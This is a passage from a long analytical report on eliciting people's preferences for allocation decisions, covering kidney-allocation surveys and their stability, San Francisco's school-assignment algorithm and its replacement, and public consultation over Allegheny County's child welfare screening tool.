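Presumably few of the online workers were waiting for a kidney. The Moral Machine experiment (Awad and colleagues, 2018) similarly asked the general public about self-driving cars. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) describes how participants decided whether a car should harm its passengers or pedestrians in scenarios that varied details such as the people's demographics. Other researchers then used the answers to train models that predict what individuals and groups would choose.

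Asking the public makes more sense for cars than for kidneys. Almost everyone walks or drives on roads, so the public and the people affected are nearly the same. Kidney rules mostly affect a much smaller group, who spend years on dialysis and may die waiting. They know what the wait is like and suffer if the rule is bad. There is still a case for including everyone else, because anyone may one day need a kidney or be asked to give one, and people who don't yet know what kind of patient they would be have less reason to favour a rule that suits their own case.

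The research that Keswani and colleagues review suggests that these groups disagree, which makes the choice between them more important. In one study, kidney specialists prioritized patients' health and preferred to leave social considerations to policymakers. In others, patients and transplant recipients in the United Kingdom and Australia thought that personal facts such as age were relevant as well as medical ones, and disagreed about how to balance the benefit of a transplant against equal access. Another study found that ethicists, health professionals and the general public preferred significantly different policies. Professionals are also not obviously better judges of every question. Freedman and colleagues doubt that medical training helps anyone decide how much it should matter that a patient has small children.

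### Asking the same question up to twenty times

A survey is of limited use if respondents would answer differently next week. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this in two studies with participants from Prolific, another website for paid online research. They asked each participant to complete ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs of patients in each session. Most pairs were random, but six appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and of their characteristics to make the repeats harder to notice. They meant three of the repeated pairs to be uncontroversial and three to divide opinion.

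In one controversial pair from the second study, patient A would gain 10 years of life from the transplant, has one elderly dependant, has waited five years, could work 20 hours a week afterwards and is underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no elderly dependants, has waited three years, could work 40 hours and is obese. Participants gave A the kidney 53% of the time.

A participant's stability for a pair is the share of times they chose whichever patient they chose more often, so it runs from 50% to 100%. The averages were as follows:

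| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| People recruited | 30 | 82 |
| People who gave at least 300 answers, and whose results count | 19 | 52 |
| Characteristics per patient | 4 | 5 |
| Stability on the three uncontroversial pairs | 99.0% to 99.5% | 99.0% to 99.6% |
| Stability on the three pairs meant to be controversial | 89.7% to 95.3% | 85.8% to 87.9% |

Only one of the three "controversial" pairs in the first study really divided the participants, and answers to it were the least stable of the six pairs. In the second study, all three controversial pairs divided participants. Stability also varied widely between individuals. Some gave the same answer to a controversial pair every time, others split their answers evenly, and only 5 of the 52 were perfectly stable on all six pairs.

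If each answer is independent of the others, an average stability of 86% implies that about one in five answers to the hard questions would change if the researchers asked them twice, which is more than one might expect. Someone who picks their less usual option 14% of the time has a 2 × 0.14 × 0.86, or about 24%, chance of giving one usual and one less usual answer, in either order. The average over all participants is somewhat lower, because very steady people hardly ever disagree with themselves. With the standard deviation of about 14 percentage points that Boerstler and colleagues report, it is roughly 20%.

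The measure also overstates how stable people's answers are when they have no settled view. Someone who answered by tossing a coin all twenty times would rarely get exactly ten heads, so they would appear to be about 59% stable on average.

Boerstler and colleagues looked for causes of the instability, and carelessness does not seem to be the main one. In the second study, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. On the controversial pairs, they also took longer when they departed from their usual choice. For the pair described above, they took an average of 13.7 seconds to give those answers and 9.1 seconds to give their usual one. The number of differences between the patients did not explain much either, since answers to one uncontroversial pair were 99% stable even though the patients differed on all five characteristics.

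The best explanation was that people waver when the two patients seem almost equally deserving. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each participant's choices, with a weight for each characteristic, and used it to score both patients in every repeated pair. Answers were less stable when the two scores were closer (the correlation was 0.43 for the controversial pairs). Easy cases reveal little about how someone trades one consideration against another, so a model of a person's preferences has to learn this from hard cases, where the answers are least reliable.

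In a second analysis in the same paper, the researchers trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed about 80% of the time, while models of different people agreed 73% to 75% of the time. These figures are weak evidence that people agree with themselves barely more than with strangers, for two reasons. First, sixty answers are not many to train a model on. When the researchers trained models on answers from a perfectly consistent artificial rule, the models for different sessions still agreed only 88% to 89% of the time, so more than half of the apparent inconsistency can arise even when the answers are perfectly consistent. Second, the models used to compare different people were trained on all of each person's sessions, so they had much more data than the single-session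 models.

### Noise, indecision or a change of mind

These samples were small, and many recruits dropped out. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale. Of 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions. The patients now had eight characteristics, and six pairs of patients again came up twice in each session. Participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair, and did so more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Their answers were again less stable on more difficult pairs. This time, the researchers estimated difficulty only from the pairs that did not repeat, so that changing answers on a repeated pair could not make it look difficult. People who stay for three sessions may be more conscientious than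 those who leave, so the general public's answers could be less stable.

Participants seemed to change in different ways. Some relied on fewer characteristics as the sessions went on, giving more and more weight to the one they cared about most. Others considered many characteristics throughout and wavered on particular pairs, though their overall approach stayed much the same. A third group, 153 of the 404, changed both their answers and the importance they gave to each characteristic. The researchers divided the groups at the median, so about half of the participants had to count as unstable. Models trained on each person's own answers made mistakes 16 percentage points more often for the third group than for the steadiest one.

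A designer needs to know why such changes happened before deciding whether to follow them. Keswani and colleagues give the example of the people who came to rely on fewer characteristics. They may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, in which case their earlier answers are the better guide, or they may have worked out what they cared about, in which case their later answers are. The choices alone do not show which happened, because both explanations predict the same choices.

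Interviews by Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues show more of how people reach their answers. The researchers asked 20 members of the American public to imagine helping a hospital committee set its kidney policy, and to think aloud while considering three pairs of patients. They took two of the pairs from the stability study because many people had changed their answers to them. Four interviewees changed their minds about whether a characteristic mattered while explaining their reasons. One of them had said that a patient's ability to work should not count, but then used it as a sign of quality of life after the transplant. Six interviewees expressed doubts about their judgements. Another interviewee chose a patient with a dependant and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

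So at least some instability comes from people thinking, as with the shift workers in the previous section, who discovered preferences by answering questions about their schedules. Treating all of it as noise would mean discarding the answers that people had considered most carefully. But the interviewer asked for reasons, which online surveys usually don't do. Someone clicking through sixty pairs after work may not be thinking as carefully as an interviewee who changes their mind while explaining an answer.

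### How people reason about the patients

A weighted sum may also be the wrong model. Ten of the 20 interviewees used thresholds or otherwise treated a characteristic as more than a simple quantity. For some of them, having dependants mattered but the number did not. One said that a child losing a parent is an enormous harm, and did not want to weigh one child's loss against two. Several counted time on the waiting list only after about five years, because the interviewer had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Two thought that dependants mattered only if the dependants or the patient were young. A weighted sum cannot represent any of these rules exactly, because it adds the same amount for each extra child or year, whatever the patient's other characteristics.

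When the choice was hard, some interviewees ignored the smaller differences and based their decision on the one characteristic that remained. Others gave each patient points for every advantage. Many, when asked to compare several descriptions of how they decided, picked the one about assigning weights and adding them up, but they could say only which characteristics mattered more, not by how much.

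Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built models that can represent such rules. Their software learns how a person treats each characteristic, including any thresholds, and then adds up the results. They tested it on the choices collected by Boerstler and colleagues. For one participant, it found that the first dependant mattered much more than the second, and that years of life gained mattered only if the patient had no dependants. Yet it predicted people's choices hardly any better than a weighted sum. Both were right 90% of the time on data from the first study. On data from the second, the new models were right 90% of the time and the weighted sum 89%.

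Such a close result is less surprising if people sometimes change their answers. Some of the remaining 10% must be answers that the same person would have changed on another day, and no model can predict those reliably. Most random pairs also have a fairly clear winner that many different rules would pick. The advantage of the newer models is that a participant can read the rule and object to it. This matters for kidney allocation because there is no correct answer to check the model against. One interviewee's main worry about AI in this field was that "they don't think like me". However, Cousins and colleagues say they have not yet tested whether people understand and trust the rules their software produces.

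### What designers can do about unstable answers

The most obvious remedy is to ask each question more than once and use the most frequent answer. If someone gives their less usual answer 14% of the time, independently, that answer will be the majority about 5% of the time with three askings and about 2% with five. This works well for random slips, but it doesn't help when someone is torn, and if someone has changed their mind, it mixes the old view with the new one. It also requires more answers from each person, and in the second of Boerstler and colleagues' studies, only 29 of 82 recruits gave all 600.

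Boerstler and colleagues want repeated questions for decisions as serious as who gets a kidney. They consider a single session adequate where people are likely to have clear preferences, or where 80% to 90% stability is good enough, as it might be for a choice of snack.

Surveys can also let people say that they are undecided. Boerstler and colleagues point to work by McElfresh and others on indecision modelling, which treats indecision as part of a person's preferences. In a simple version, a person chooses patient A if A's score is higher than B's by more than some threshold t, chooses B if B's score is higher by more than t, and is otherwise undecided. Someone who looks erratic when forced to choose may be consistent, because they are undecided about the same pair every time. The kidney still has to go to someone, and as Boerstler and colleagues point out, the patients care who gets it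 even if the respondent is indifferent. But a designer who knows that respondents are undecided can settle the case with a rule that people have agreed on for that purpose, such as time spent waiting or a lottery, instead of treating a passing mood as a preference.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compares language models' choices with people's in simplified versions of these dilemmas. Fine-tuning, which here means further training that adjusts a small part of the model, brought a model's choices closer to people's and made it undecided more often, but it was still poor at judging when indecision was appropriate.

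Keswani, Cousins and colleagues favour modelling different kinds of people differently. A model could give more weight to recent answers for people who are still working out their views, and use methods that tolerate noise for people whose answers vary at random. Some evidence supports not using a single model for everyone. In every group, a language model trained on half of all participants' answers predicted individuals less well than models trained on their own answers. However, this approach requires the designer to know which kind each person is, and the researchers concede that choices alone rarely reveal this. They recommend also asking people for their reasons.

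Unstable answers also matter less when the decision draws on many people. Suppose that 54% of a large population would usually choose patient A, and that everyone gives the opposite answer 14% of the time. A survey would then find 0.54 × 0.86 + 0.46 × 0.14, or about 53%, in favour of A. Wavering makes the majority look smaller but does not reverse it, as long as people waver equally in both directions. Instability is therefore a modest problem for a survey like that of Freedman and colleagues, which had 289 respondents and used only the order of the profiles. It is a serious problem for a small panel or a tool that imitates a single doctor's judgement. In Pittsburgh, the models of three employees held 46% of the vote, and nobody checked whether those employees would have given the same answers a month later.

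### The American transplant network asks its community

The surveys described so far were done for research. In 2022 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the rules for allocating organs in the United States, ran one as part of writing a policy for kidneys from dead donors, which go to people on a national waiting list. The existing rules sort candidates into classes with hard boundaries, such as whether they are within a certain distance of the donor hospital. The network wanted to replace the classes with "continuous distribution", in which every candidate has a single score that combines all the relevant considerations, so someone has to decide how much each consideration contributes to the score.

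Larkin (2022), in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys*, reports how the network asked. From 27 January to 23 March, anyone could go to its website and compare eight kinds of candidate in pairs:

- a medically urgent candidate, who can no longer have dialysis;
- one whose expected lifespan is an excellent match for the kidney;
- one who is biologically very hard to match;
- a child;
- someone who once donated an organ while alive;
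- someone who needs a kidney after a liver transplant;
- someone who has waited a long time, such as 10 to 15 years;
- someone very near the donor hospital.

For each pair, participants said which candidate should have priority and how strongly they felt, from 1 for equal importance to 9 for extreme importance. The Analytic Hierarchy Process turned these ratings into weights by treating them as ratios. If someone rates urgency 3 against waiting time, waiting time 3 against nearness, and urgency 9 against nearness, the weights are in the proportion 9 to 3 to 1, or 69%, 23% and 8%. Real ratings are seldom this consistent, so the technique calculates the weights that fit them best. Unlike a plain choice between two patients, the scale lets people express how strongly they hold a view.

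Participants ranked urgency first overall and nearness last. They also put former living donors ahead of people who had waited 10 to 15 years. One living donor commented that the promise of priority had been part of the bargain and that breaking it would be bad faith. In many of the other comparisons, participants had only moderate preferences or none.

In their comments, participants expressed views that the format could not capture. Several wanted nearness to count for more for lower-quality kidneys, because these tolerate long journeys less well. Others thought that the few patients who cannot have dialysis should go through a separate exceptions process, and one feared that hospitals would game a priority for urgency. Like the interviewees who counted dependants only in some circumstances, these participants did not believe that one fixed weight could be right for every case.

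The network had 431 participants. Transplant hospital professionals made up 65%, other transplant, medical or research professionals 11%, staff of the organisations that recover organs 8%, and specialists from tissue-matching laboratories 6%. Patients made up 10%, or about 43 people. Most of them had already had a transplant or were relatives of someone who had, so candidates still waiting for a kidney, whose chances depend most directly on the new score, were a small part of this group. The general public and others made up 1%, perhaps four people.

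Larkin acknowledges that the overall result leans towards hospital professionals and also reports a version that weights the six groups equally. Equal weighting only partly corrects the imbalance, and it cannot add the views of people who never took part. Four of the six groups consist of professionals, so professionals' combined share falls only from 90% to 67%, while the patients' share rises from 10% to 17%. The last group also gets 17%, but it has only a handful of people, so each of their answers counts as much as those of dozens of hospital professionals.

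The report gives no measure of whether participants would have answered the same way on another day. Staff also reworded one of the eight descriptions four days after the exercise opened, to make clear that the alternative to a nearby candidate was one who needed a long flight. With hundreds of answers per comparison, random inconsistency probably had little effect on the overall weights. The shortage of patients among participants is a more serious weakness, because surveying more people in the same mix would not have fixed it.

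Larkin reminds the network's kidney committee that the exercise was not an opinion poll. The committee was to consider the weights alongside its own priorities and the requirements of federal law, and then choose which policies to simulate. This arrangement counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder. OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata* (2022) likewise describes the results as insight into trends within and between groups. By January 2023 the committee had its first simulations of different sets of weights, and Larkin and White (2023) report in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata* that it later requested a second round.

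*Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* describes a new program that cut the time needed to simulate one year of allocation from more than six hours to about 15 seconds. Its developers simulated 50,000 possible kidney policies and built a website where committee members could explore the results and search for policies that best met several goals. The committee can therefore see how a weight would affect patients, which the 2022 participants could not. Someone who gives nearness a low rating may reconsider after learning how many kidneys would be wasted in transit. But the website also shifts the decisive value judgements to the committee members who use it, unless the network shows patients the simulated outcomes and asks them again.

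The original plan was to release a proposal for public comment in 2023. In May 2026, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency responsible for the network, still used its website to contrast the "current" kidney system with a new framework, and described bringing continuous distribution to all organs as work in progress. This suggests that, four years after the exercise, the weights were still not being used to decide who gets a kidney.

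## School places in San Francisco: when every option on the list is poor

Most people who answered the kidney surveys were choosing for strangers, whereas parents in San Francisco choose for their own children. Since 2011, they have ranked the public elementary schools they would like their children to attend, and software has used the rankings to assign places. The city's school board voted in 2018 to replace this system, but it was still in use in 2026.

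### How the lists become places

A family can list any elementary school in the San Francisco Unified School District (SFUSD), and as many schools as it likes. If a school has more applicants than places, siblings of current pupils come first, followed by children from neighbourhoods whose schools have the lowest test scores. Living near the school counts for less, and a lottery breaks the remaining ties. According to *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi, 2021), the district assigns places with a variant of an algorithm called Top Trading Cycles.

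In a simplified example, three schools have one place each and three children apply:

| Child | Priority | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Has a sister at Hill | Park | Hill | Bay |
| Ben | Lives in a low-scoring area | Hill | Park | Bay |
| Chloe | None | Park | Hill | Bay |

The algorithm first provisionally gives each place to the child with the highest priority for it. Ana holds Hill because of her sister, and Ben holds both Park and Bay, where no applicant has a sibling. Ana wants Park and Ben wants Hill, so they swap and both get their first choice. Ben gives up Bay, which goes to Chloe. With more children, a swap can involve a loop of three or more, and the algorithm repeats the process with whoever is left.

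No further trade could improve one child's place without worsening another's. Families also have no reason to misreport what they want. Chloe could not have done better with a different list, because Ana and Ben would have swapped whatever she wrote.

### Why the board voted to replace the system

The district had three stated goals: to reverse racial isolation and the concentration of underserved pupils in the same schools, to give fair access to opportunities, and to be transparent at every stage. By December 2018 the board had concluded that segregation had increased since 2011. Many schools were more segregated than the neighbourhoods around them. The system had not achieved its first goal, although the comparison over time does not prove that the algorithm caused the increase in segregation. SFUSD (2018) reported a unanimous vote to develop a replacement that would be more predictable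 and give families better access to schools near home.

Transparency had also failed. None of the 13 parents Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi interviewed felt they clearly understood the algorithm. Parents call it "the lottery", and many believe it is mostly random. Some people had told one parent to list as many schools as possible, while others had told her that listing only two would improve her chances. The second piece of advice is wrong, because a shorter list cannot raise a child's chances at the schools on it and leaves the family with no say if both are full. Yet these parents were well educated, and all 12 who gave details of their background had a graduate in the household.

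The record on fair access is more mixed. Robertson and colleagues analysed the applications of 4,594 children due to start kindergarten in 2017. Of those with priority because they lived in a low-scoring area, 96% were assigned their first choice, compared with 58% of the others. Yet the children with priority enrolled in schools where, on average, 45.0% of third-graders met the state's standard in English, compared with 57.2% at the other children's schools.

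But the average school in the priority children's own neighbourhoods scored only 31.6%. By this measure, choice closed about half of the gap between those schools and the ones other children attended. Test scores reflect a school's intake as well as its teaching, so the real benefit may have been smaller. Still, critics of the system should take into account the families who used it to get into a school they preferred.

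### Three assumptions about preferences

Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, use the case to criticise any system that aggregates individual preferences. They argue that such systems rely on three assumptions: that people have fixed preferences over the options, that these preferences reflect all of their relevant values and needs, and that some aggregate of the preferences is best for the group.

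San Francisco parents rarely started with fixed preferences. They had 72 elementary schools to research, and one parent compared the school tours to a full-time job. To save time, they relied on other parents, in person and online. White, well-off parents told the researchers that their peers strongly favoured a few "best" schools, which often had more white and well-off pupils. Many parents who had struggled to form a list then defended it as the best reflection of their child's interests.

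People can reasonably work out a preference while answering, as the shift workers did when they discovered what they wanted from their schedules. But parents in San Francisco had unequal time to do this, and they often had to rely on a school's reputation.

Families' choices may also depend on the assignment rules. In 2014 Matt Kasman, a doctoral student at Stanford, simulated a proposal to put local children ahead of those from low-scoring areas. Robertson and Salehi credit his results with helping to persuade policymakers to reject it. However, the predicted increase in racial isolation was slight because the change would have affected only a few dozen pupils, according to San Francisco Public Press' *school board stalls on effort to address racial isolation*. Rachel Norton, a board member who had co-written the proposal, gave the simulations little weight because they used choices that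 parents had made under the existing rules. Her objection is reasonable, and it applies to any forecast that assumes families would list the same schools under new rules.

The second assumption fails when families need something they cannot put on a list. A mother without a car told the researchers that a counsellor had suggested a school three blocks uphill, a walk she could not manage in the rain with a kindergartner who had special needs. Few schools had bus routes, and she could not ask for one by ranking schools. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council wanted good programmes in poorly resourced neighbourhoods, with protected access for local children. It objected to a system in which children had to leave their communities to attend a good school, and pointed out that Black pupils also faced racism in racially diverse classrooms.

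The San Francisco interviews included few disadvantaged families. Robertson, Albiston and colleagues, in *Expressiveness, Cost, and Collectivism* (2023), added 14 interviews from neighbouring Oakland, where families can list up to six schools. They sought out families of colour, parents on low incomes and parents with limited English, and spoke to staff who helped people apply. One single mother took a week-long class to learn how to choose a school. Another mother said she could no longer recognise her son after the way his first-grade teacher had treated him. The 27 interviews show that some families see no school that meets their needs, but not how common such experiences are. They also suggest how a district can misread a ranking. If few disadvantaged children apply to a well-resourced school, officials may send their parents more information when the parents need transport.

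Robertson and Salehi challenge the third assumption by pointing out that San Francisco's schools would remain heavily segregated even if every child got their first choice. That would be a perfect result by the algorithm's standard, which is based only on how well each family's preferences are satisfied. Several parents said they valued diversity, but a ranked list gives them no way to coordinate. A parent might gladly choose the local school if twenty neighbours did the same, but still rank it last because she expects them to go elsewhere.

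The district's first goal was integration, and satisfying segregated preferences as fully as possible was a poor way to pursue it. Someone who thinks parents' wishes should settle the matter could accept all of this and still keep the algorithm.

### Bad information and bad options

Some parents in Robertson and Salehi's examples lacked information about schools, while others lacked a good school they could reach, and these problems need different remedies. If every parent knew everything about all 72 schools, lists based on stereotypes would change, but the mother without a car would still be unable to get her child up the hill. Her ranking was already accurate evidence of what was best for her child in the circumstances. She needed a bus or a better school nearby, which better questions could not provide.

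The same algorithm can hide this problem. If Ben's family had no car and could walk only to Bay, they would put Bay first, and Ben would keep the place he already held there. The district would record that he got his first choice, just as it would for a child whose family loved the school. The 96% success rate may include many children like him.

Some people also come to want less because less is available. Philosophers call these adaptive preferences. Jon Elster analysed them in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Ben's family has not adapted if they still want Park and would choose it as soon as a bus ran there. A family that has adapted no longer thinks of Park as a school for people like them, and might not apply even with a bus. A third family may have visited Park and decided that their child would be happier at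 Bay, among friends and away from the racism that the advisory council described.

All three families submit the same list. Asking which school they would choose if transport were free would identify the first family, but the other two would still give the same answer as each other. Only the third has a settled view that the district should simply respect. Officials therefore have reason to doubt that a family's contentment shows a school is good enough, but this doesn't justify dismissing a preference they dislike as adapted. The safer response is to improve the options and see whether people's choices change.

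Robertson and Salehi accept that preference elicitation can build trust where participants have relatively equal power and resources. They cite the Pittsburgh food project as an example, although pantry clients had no vote there. They object to relying on elicitation where the stakes are high and some participants have far more power than others.

### What else a district could ask

One of their suggestions is that families weight factors, such as distance from home or language programmes, instead of ranking schools. Families would have less research to do, and the district would learn why they want a school. If hundreds of families gave most weight to a language programme that no nearby school offered, officials would see a demand that rankings hide. But someone has to choose the factors, and a factor like average test scores could bring back much of the bias that the change was meant to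 remove.

Families could also help set the system's parameters, such as whether siblings or neighbours come first. Robertson and Salehi want families as well as officials to have access to tools like Kasman's simulations. Their third suggestion is public deliberation, in which people hear about one another's needs before settling on a rule. This takes even more of parents' time than school tours do, so Robertson and Salehi recommend short meetings and help with transport and childcare.

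Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe, in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation* (2024), propose asking people both what they want to receive and what the allocation as a whole should aim for. In the standard approach, each person i reports how much they value each item. This gives a utility uᵢ for every possible allocation, and the designer picks the allocation with the highest total utility. In the participatory approach, people also report how much they care about other aims. The designer combines these answers with uᵢ into a value vᵢ and picks the allocation with the highest total value.

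The paper's main example is dislike of inequality:

vᵢ = uᵢ − αᵢ × (average amount by which others are better off than i) − βᵢ × (average amount by which others are worse off than i)

Both averages are taken over everyone else. The average for being behind counts zero for anyone who is not better off, and the average for being ahead counts zero for anyone who is not worse off. The weights α and β measure how much a person minds being behind and being ahead, respectively.

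Suppose one division of resources gives two families utilities of 10 and 4, and another gives them 7 and 6. The standard approach picks the first because its total is 14, against 13 for the second. The participatory approach also counts the families' views on inequality. If both families have an α of 0.2 and a β of 0.1, the first division is worth 10 − 0.1 × 6 = 9.4 to one family and 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2.8 to the other, a total of 12.2. The second is worth 6.9 and 5.8, a total of 12.7, so the participatory approach picks it.

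Shirali and colleagues prove that the share of ordinary utility lost grows at most in proportion to how strongly people dislike inequality, however many people take part. The gain can be many times larger than the loss. In the worst case, one individual can still be left with little more than 1/n of the utility they would have had under the standard approach, where n is the number of people, but this happens when that approach would have given them almost everything.

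The proposal partly answers the objection to aggregation, since it lets people express a concern for others that a ranked list leaves out. It is still only a theory, and its results cover divisible goods, whereas a school place cannot be divided. It also measures inequality by people's own reports of how well off they are. A family that had adapted to a poor school would report being well off, so the formula would show little inequality to correct.

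### What San Francisco chose instead

The district's first replacement plan would have shortened the list of schools. At the end of 2020 the board approved zones, and SFUSD explained that families would choose among the 10 to 12 schools in their zone and could go outside it only for certain language or special education programmes. Families would have had fewer schools to research, and the district meant each zone to reflect the city's diversity. SFUSD's *Timeline of New Student Assignment Policy* lists 11 committee meetings and 12 community workshops during the plan's development, along with simulations by Stanford researchers.

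The district has never used the plan to assign school places. It postponed the plan because of the pandemic and then because of a push to close schools, according to The Frisc's *sfusd replacement for stressful school lottery delayed again*. In SFUSD's *April 2025 Update* (2025), staff confirmed that citywide choice would continue in 2026–27.

On 13 October 2026 the board voted 5–2 for a different approach. *“Escape Valve” No More* (Zhou, 2026), a report for The Epoch Times, describes the two options the board considered. Option B would have guaranteed a place at the neighbourhood school to families who applied on time, and let them apply to any other school with space. Option C, which the board chose, extends the guarantee to late applicants but limits other applications to citywide programmes, such as language immersion, special education and schools that run from kindergarten to eighth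 grade.

Zhou reports that the parents' survey had favoured Option B. *舊金山小學改採就近優先入學 家長憂未來難跨區就讀*, in the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal, gives figures from the survey's 2,978 responses. A guaranteed place near home appealed to 82%, and 96% thought it important to choose the school that best suited their child. Only 48% thought that Option C might meet their family's needs, and 65% were unsure whether the district would invest in their local school. Parents can consistently want both a guarantee and a choice, since the two conflict mainly for families whose nearest school is poor.

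Matt Alexander, a board member who supported the change, argued that choice lets the families best able to navigate the system escape poor schools. Without it, in his view, the district will have to improve every school. Alexander takes the problem of bad options seriously, but the change removes most of the choice before the options have improved. The deputy superintendent told the board that such a turnaround takes at least five to ten years. Adlah Chisti, a parent interviewed for KALW's *The end of the San Francisco enrollment lottery* (2026), takes two buses to get her child to a school outside her neighbourhood. She says many schools in her neighbourhood lack counsellors or social workers. In 2017, about three-quarters of the children with priority from low-scoring areas enrolled outside those areas. Under Option C, families like theirs would depend on getting into a citywide programme.

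Alida Fisher, who voted against the plan, told the board that neighbourhood schools would "by definition be segregated schools". Her fear is reasonable, given how segregated the city's neighbourhoods are. But many schools had become more segregated than their neighbourhoods under the choice system, so the change could reduce segregation in some of them. The result will depend on how many families leave for private schools and on where the district draws the boundaries, which it has not decided.

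A partly new board will make the final decision, because Fisher lost her seat in November (Boehm, 2026, *Tim Tung, Autumn Brown Garibay win final two S.F. school board seats*). SFUSD (2026) describes the October vote as setting a direction and promises to work out the details with families before the board votes again on 13 April 2027. If the policy passes, it will apply to children who enrol for the 2028–29 school year. Until then, parents will keep ranking schools under the system that the board voted to replace in 2018.

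## Child welfare and housing in Allegheny County: design workshops with the people being scored

Parents in San Francisco submit a list of preferences, but Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, scores families and homeless people from government records without asking them what they want. One tool helps staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, and another helps them decide who gets housing first. Researchers have since asked some of the people affected about both tools, and several questioned whether the county should use them.

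### What the screening score predicts

When someone reports a family to the county's child welfare hotline, a call screener recommends whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending an investigator, or to screen it out. State law requires an immediate investigation of the most serious allegations. The county can choose whether to investigate the rest, and since August 2016 its screeners have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help them make their recommendations. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the tool uses more than 100 facts about each child from 21 sources, including child protection records, publicly funded mental health and addiction services, and the county jail.

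The tool estimates how likely a judge is to order the child's removal from home within two years (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024) and converts the estimate into a score from 1 to 20. The county's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, instead describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". Removal and harm are different, because a court can remove a child who would have been safe at home, and some abused children are never removed. The county argues that removal is a reasonably independent measure, since a judge decides and the parents, the child and the county all have lawyers. But the judge hears only the cases that the county brings.

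The county has better evidence in hospital records. Children with the highest removal score went to hospital for self-inflicted injuries at a rate of 0.65%, compared with 0.03% for those with the lowest. The score therefore tracks at least some real harm, though it is far from precise. At launch its "area under the curve" was 70%, which means that a randomly chosen child whom a court later removed would have a higher score than a randomly chosen child whom it did not about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

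Every child in the household gets a score, and the screener sees only the highest. The first version of the tool predicted both whether a child would be removed from home and whether someone would report the child again if the county did not investigate. In an example from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' methodology report, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), an older child scores 12 for removal and 15 for a new report, while a younger one scores 7 and 11, so the screener sees 15. The county dropped the second prediction in late 2018 because a family can be reported repeatedly for reasons other than serious abuse.

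A score of 18 to 20 now triggers a "high-risk protocol" if any child in the home is under 16, and a score of 12 or less triggers a "low-risk protocol" if every child is at least 7. The screener sees the label instead of the number, and the investigator who visits the home never sees the score. The software defaults to investigating high-risk referrals and not investigating low-risk ones, but supervisors can override it. From December 2016 to November 2018, staff accepted the default in 61% of the referrals that the tool had marked for investigation, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

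### Whether the tool has helped

Anyone who wants to abolish the tool has to address how screeners made decisions without it. Screeners investigated 48% of the lowest-risk reports, although only 1% of those children went into care within two years, and they screened out a quarter of the children the model would have rated as highest risk.

The county also credits the tool with reducing racial disparities. Its review cites Rittenhouse and colleagues, who found that the gap between Black and white children in investigation rates for the highest-risk referrals fell from 10.6% to 1.8%. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, a critical study of public consultation by Pandey and Saxena (2026), cites a less favourable result from Cheng and colleagues. They calculated in 2022 that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity, which the screeners' judgement reduced to 9%.

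These findings can both be true because Rittenhouse and colleagues compare screeners who have the tool with screeners before they had it, whereas Cheng and colleagues compare screeners who have the tool with the tool alone. Together they suggest that the county's results depend on staff feeling free to disagree with the score. Caseworkers elsewhere seem to use scores similarly. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they ignored middling scores and rarely changed a decision to match the algorithm.

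### Whom the county consulted

Few agencies do as much before launching an algorithm as Allegheny County did. The county held three early meetings about the project with what it calls "key external stakeholders and funders", and three open community meetings to which it invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the American Civil Liberties Union. It also commissioned an ethical review, published its reply and paid for two outside evaluations. One of these evaluations, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), reports that stakeholders "overwhelmingly applauded" the department's efforts to be transparent.

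The evaluation lists county staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge as stakeholders. Pandey and Saxena found no sign in the official documents they collected that families the tool had scored took part. The recorded discussion was also narrow. People at the community meetings asked whether the tool would collect new data about families, and presenters replied that it used only data the county already owned.

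A study of documents cannot rule out that a parent attended an open meeting without any official recording it. The county says feedback from the meetings influenced the project throughout, but its published answers include no example of a change that a parent asked for.

### Comfort, fairness and alternatives

Anna Brown, Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues later held the conversations with families that are missing from the official record. For *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (2019), they ran workshops with 83 people, including families with experience of the child welfare system, agency employees and service providers, and asked about their concerns over algorithms in child welfare decisions. Participants were uncomfortable largely because they distrusted the existing system. A parent who thinks caseworkers treat her unfairly has little reason to welcome software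 that advises those caseworkers.

Brown and colleagues recommend more transparency and better communication to make people more comfortable. Two of them, Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, had helped design the Allegheny tool, so they knew such systems in detail and had an interest in people accepting them. Comfort is also an awkward goal, because an agency can make people more comfortable with a bad tool by explaining it well.

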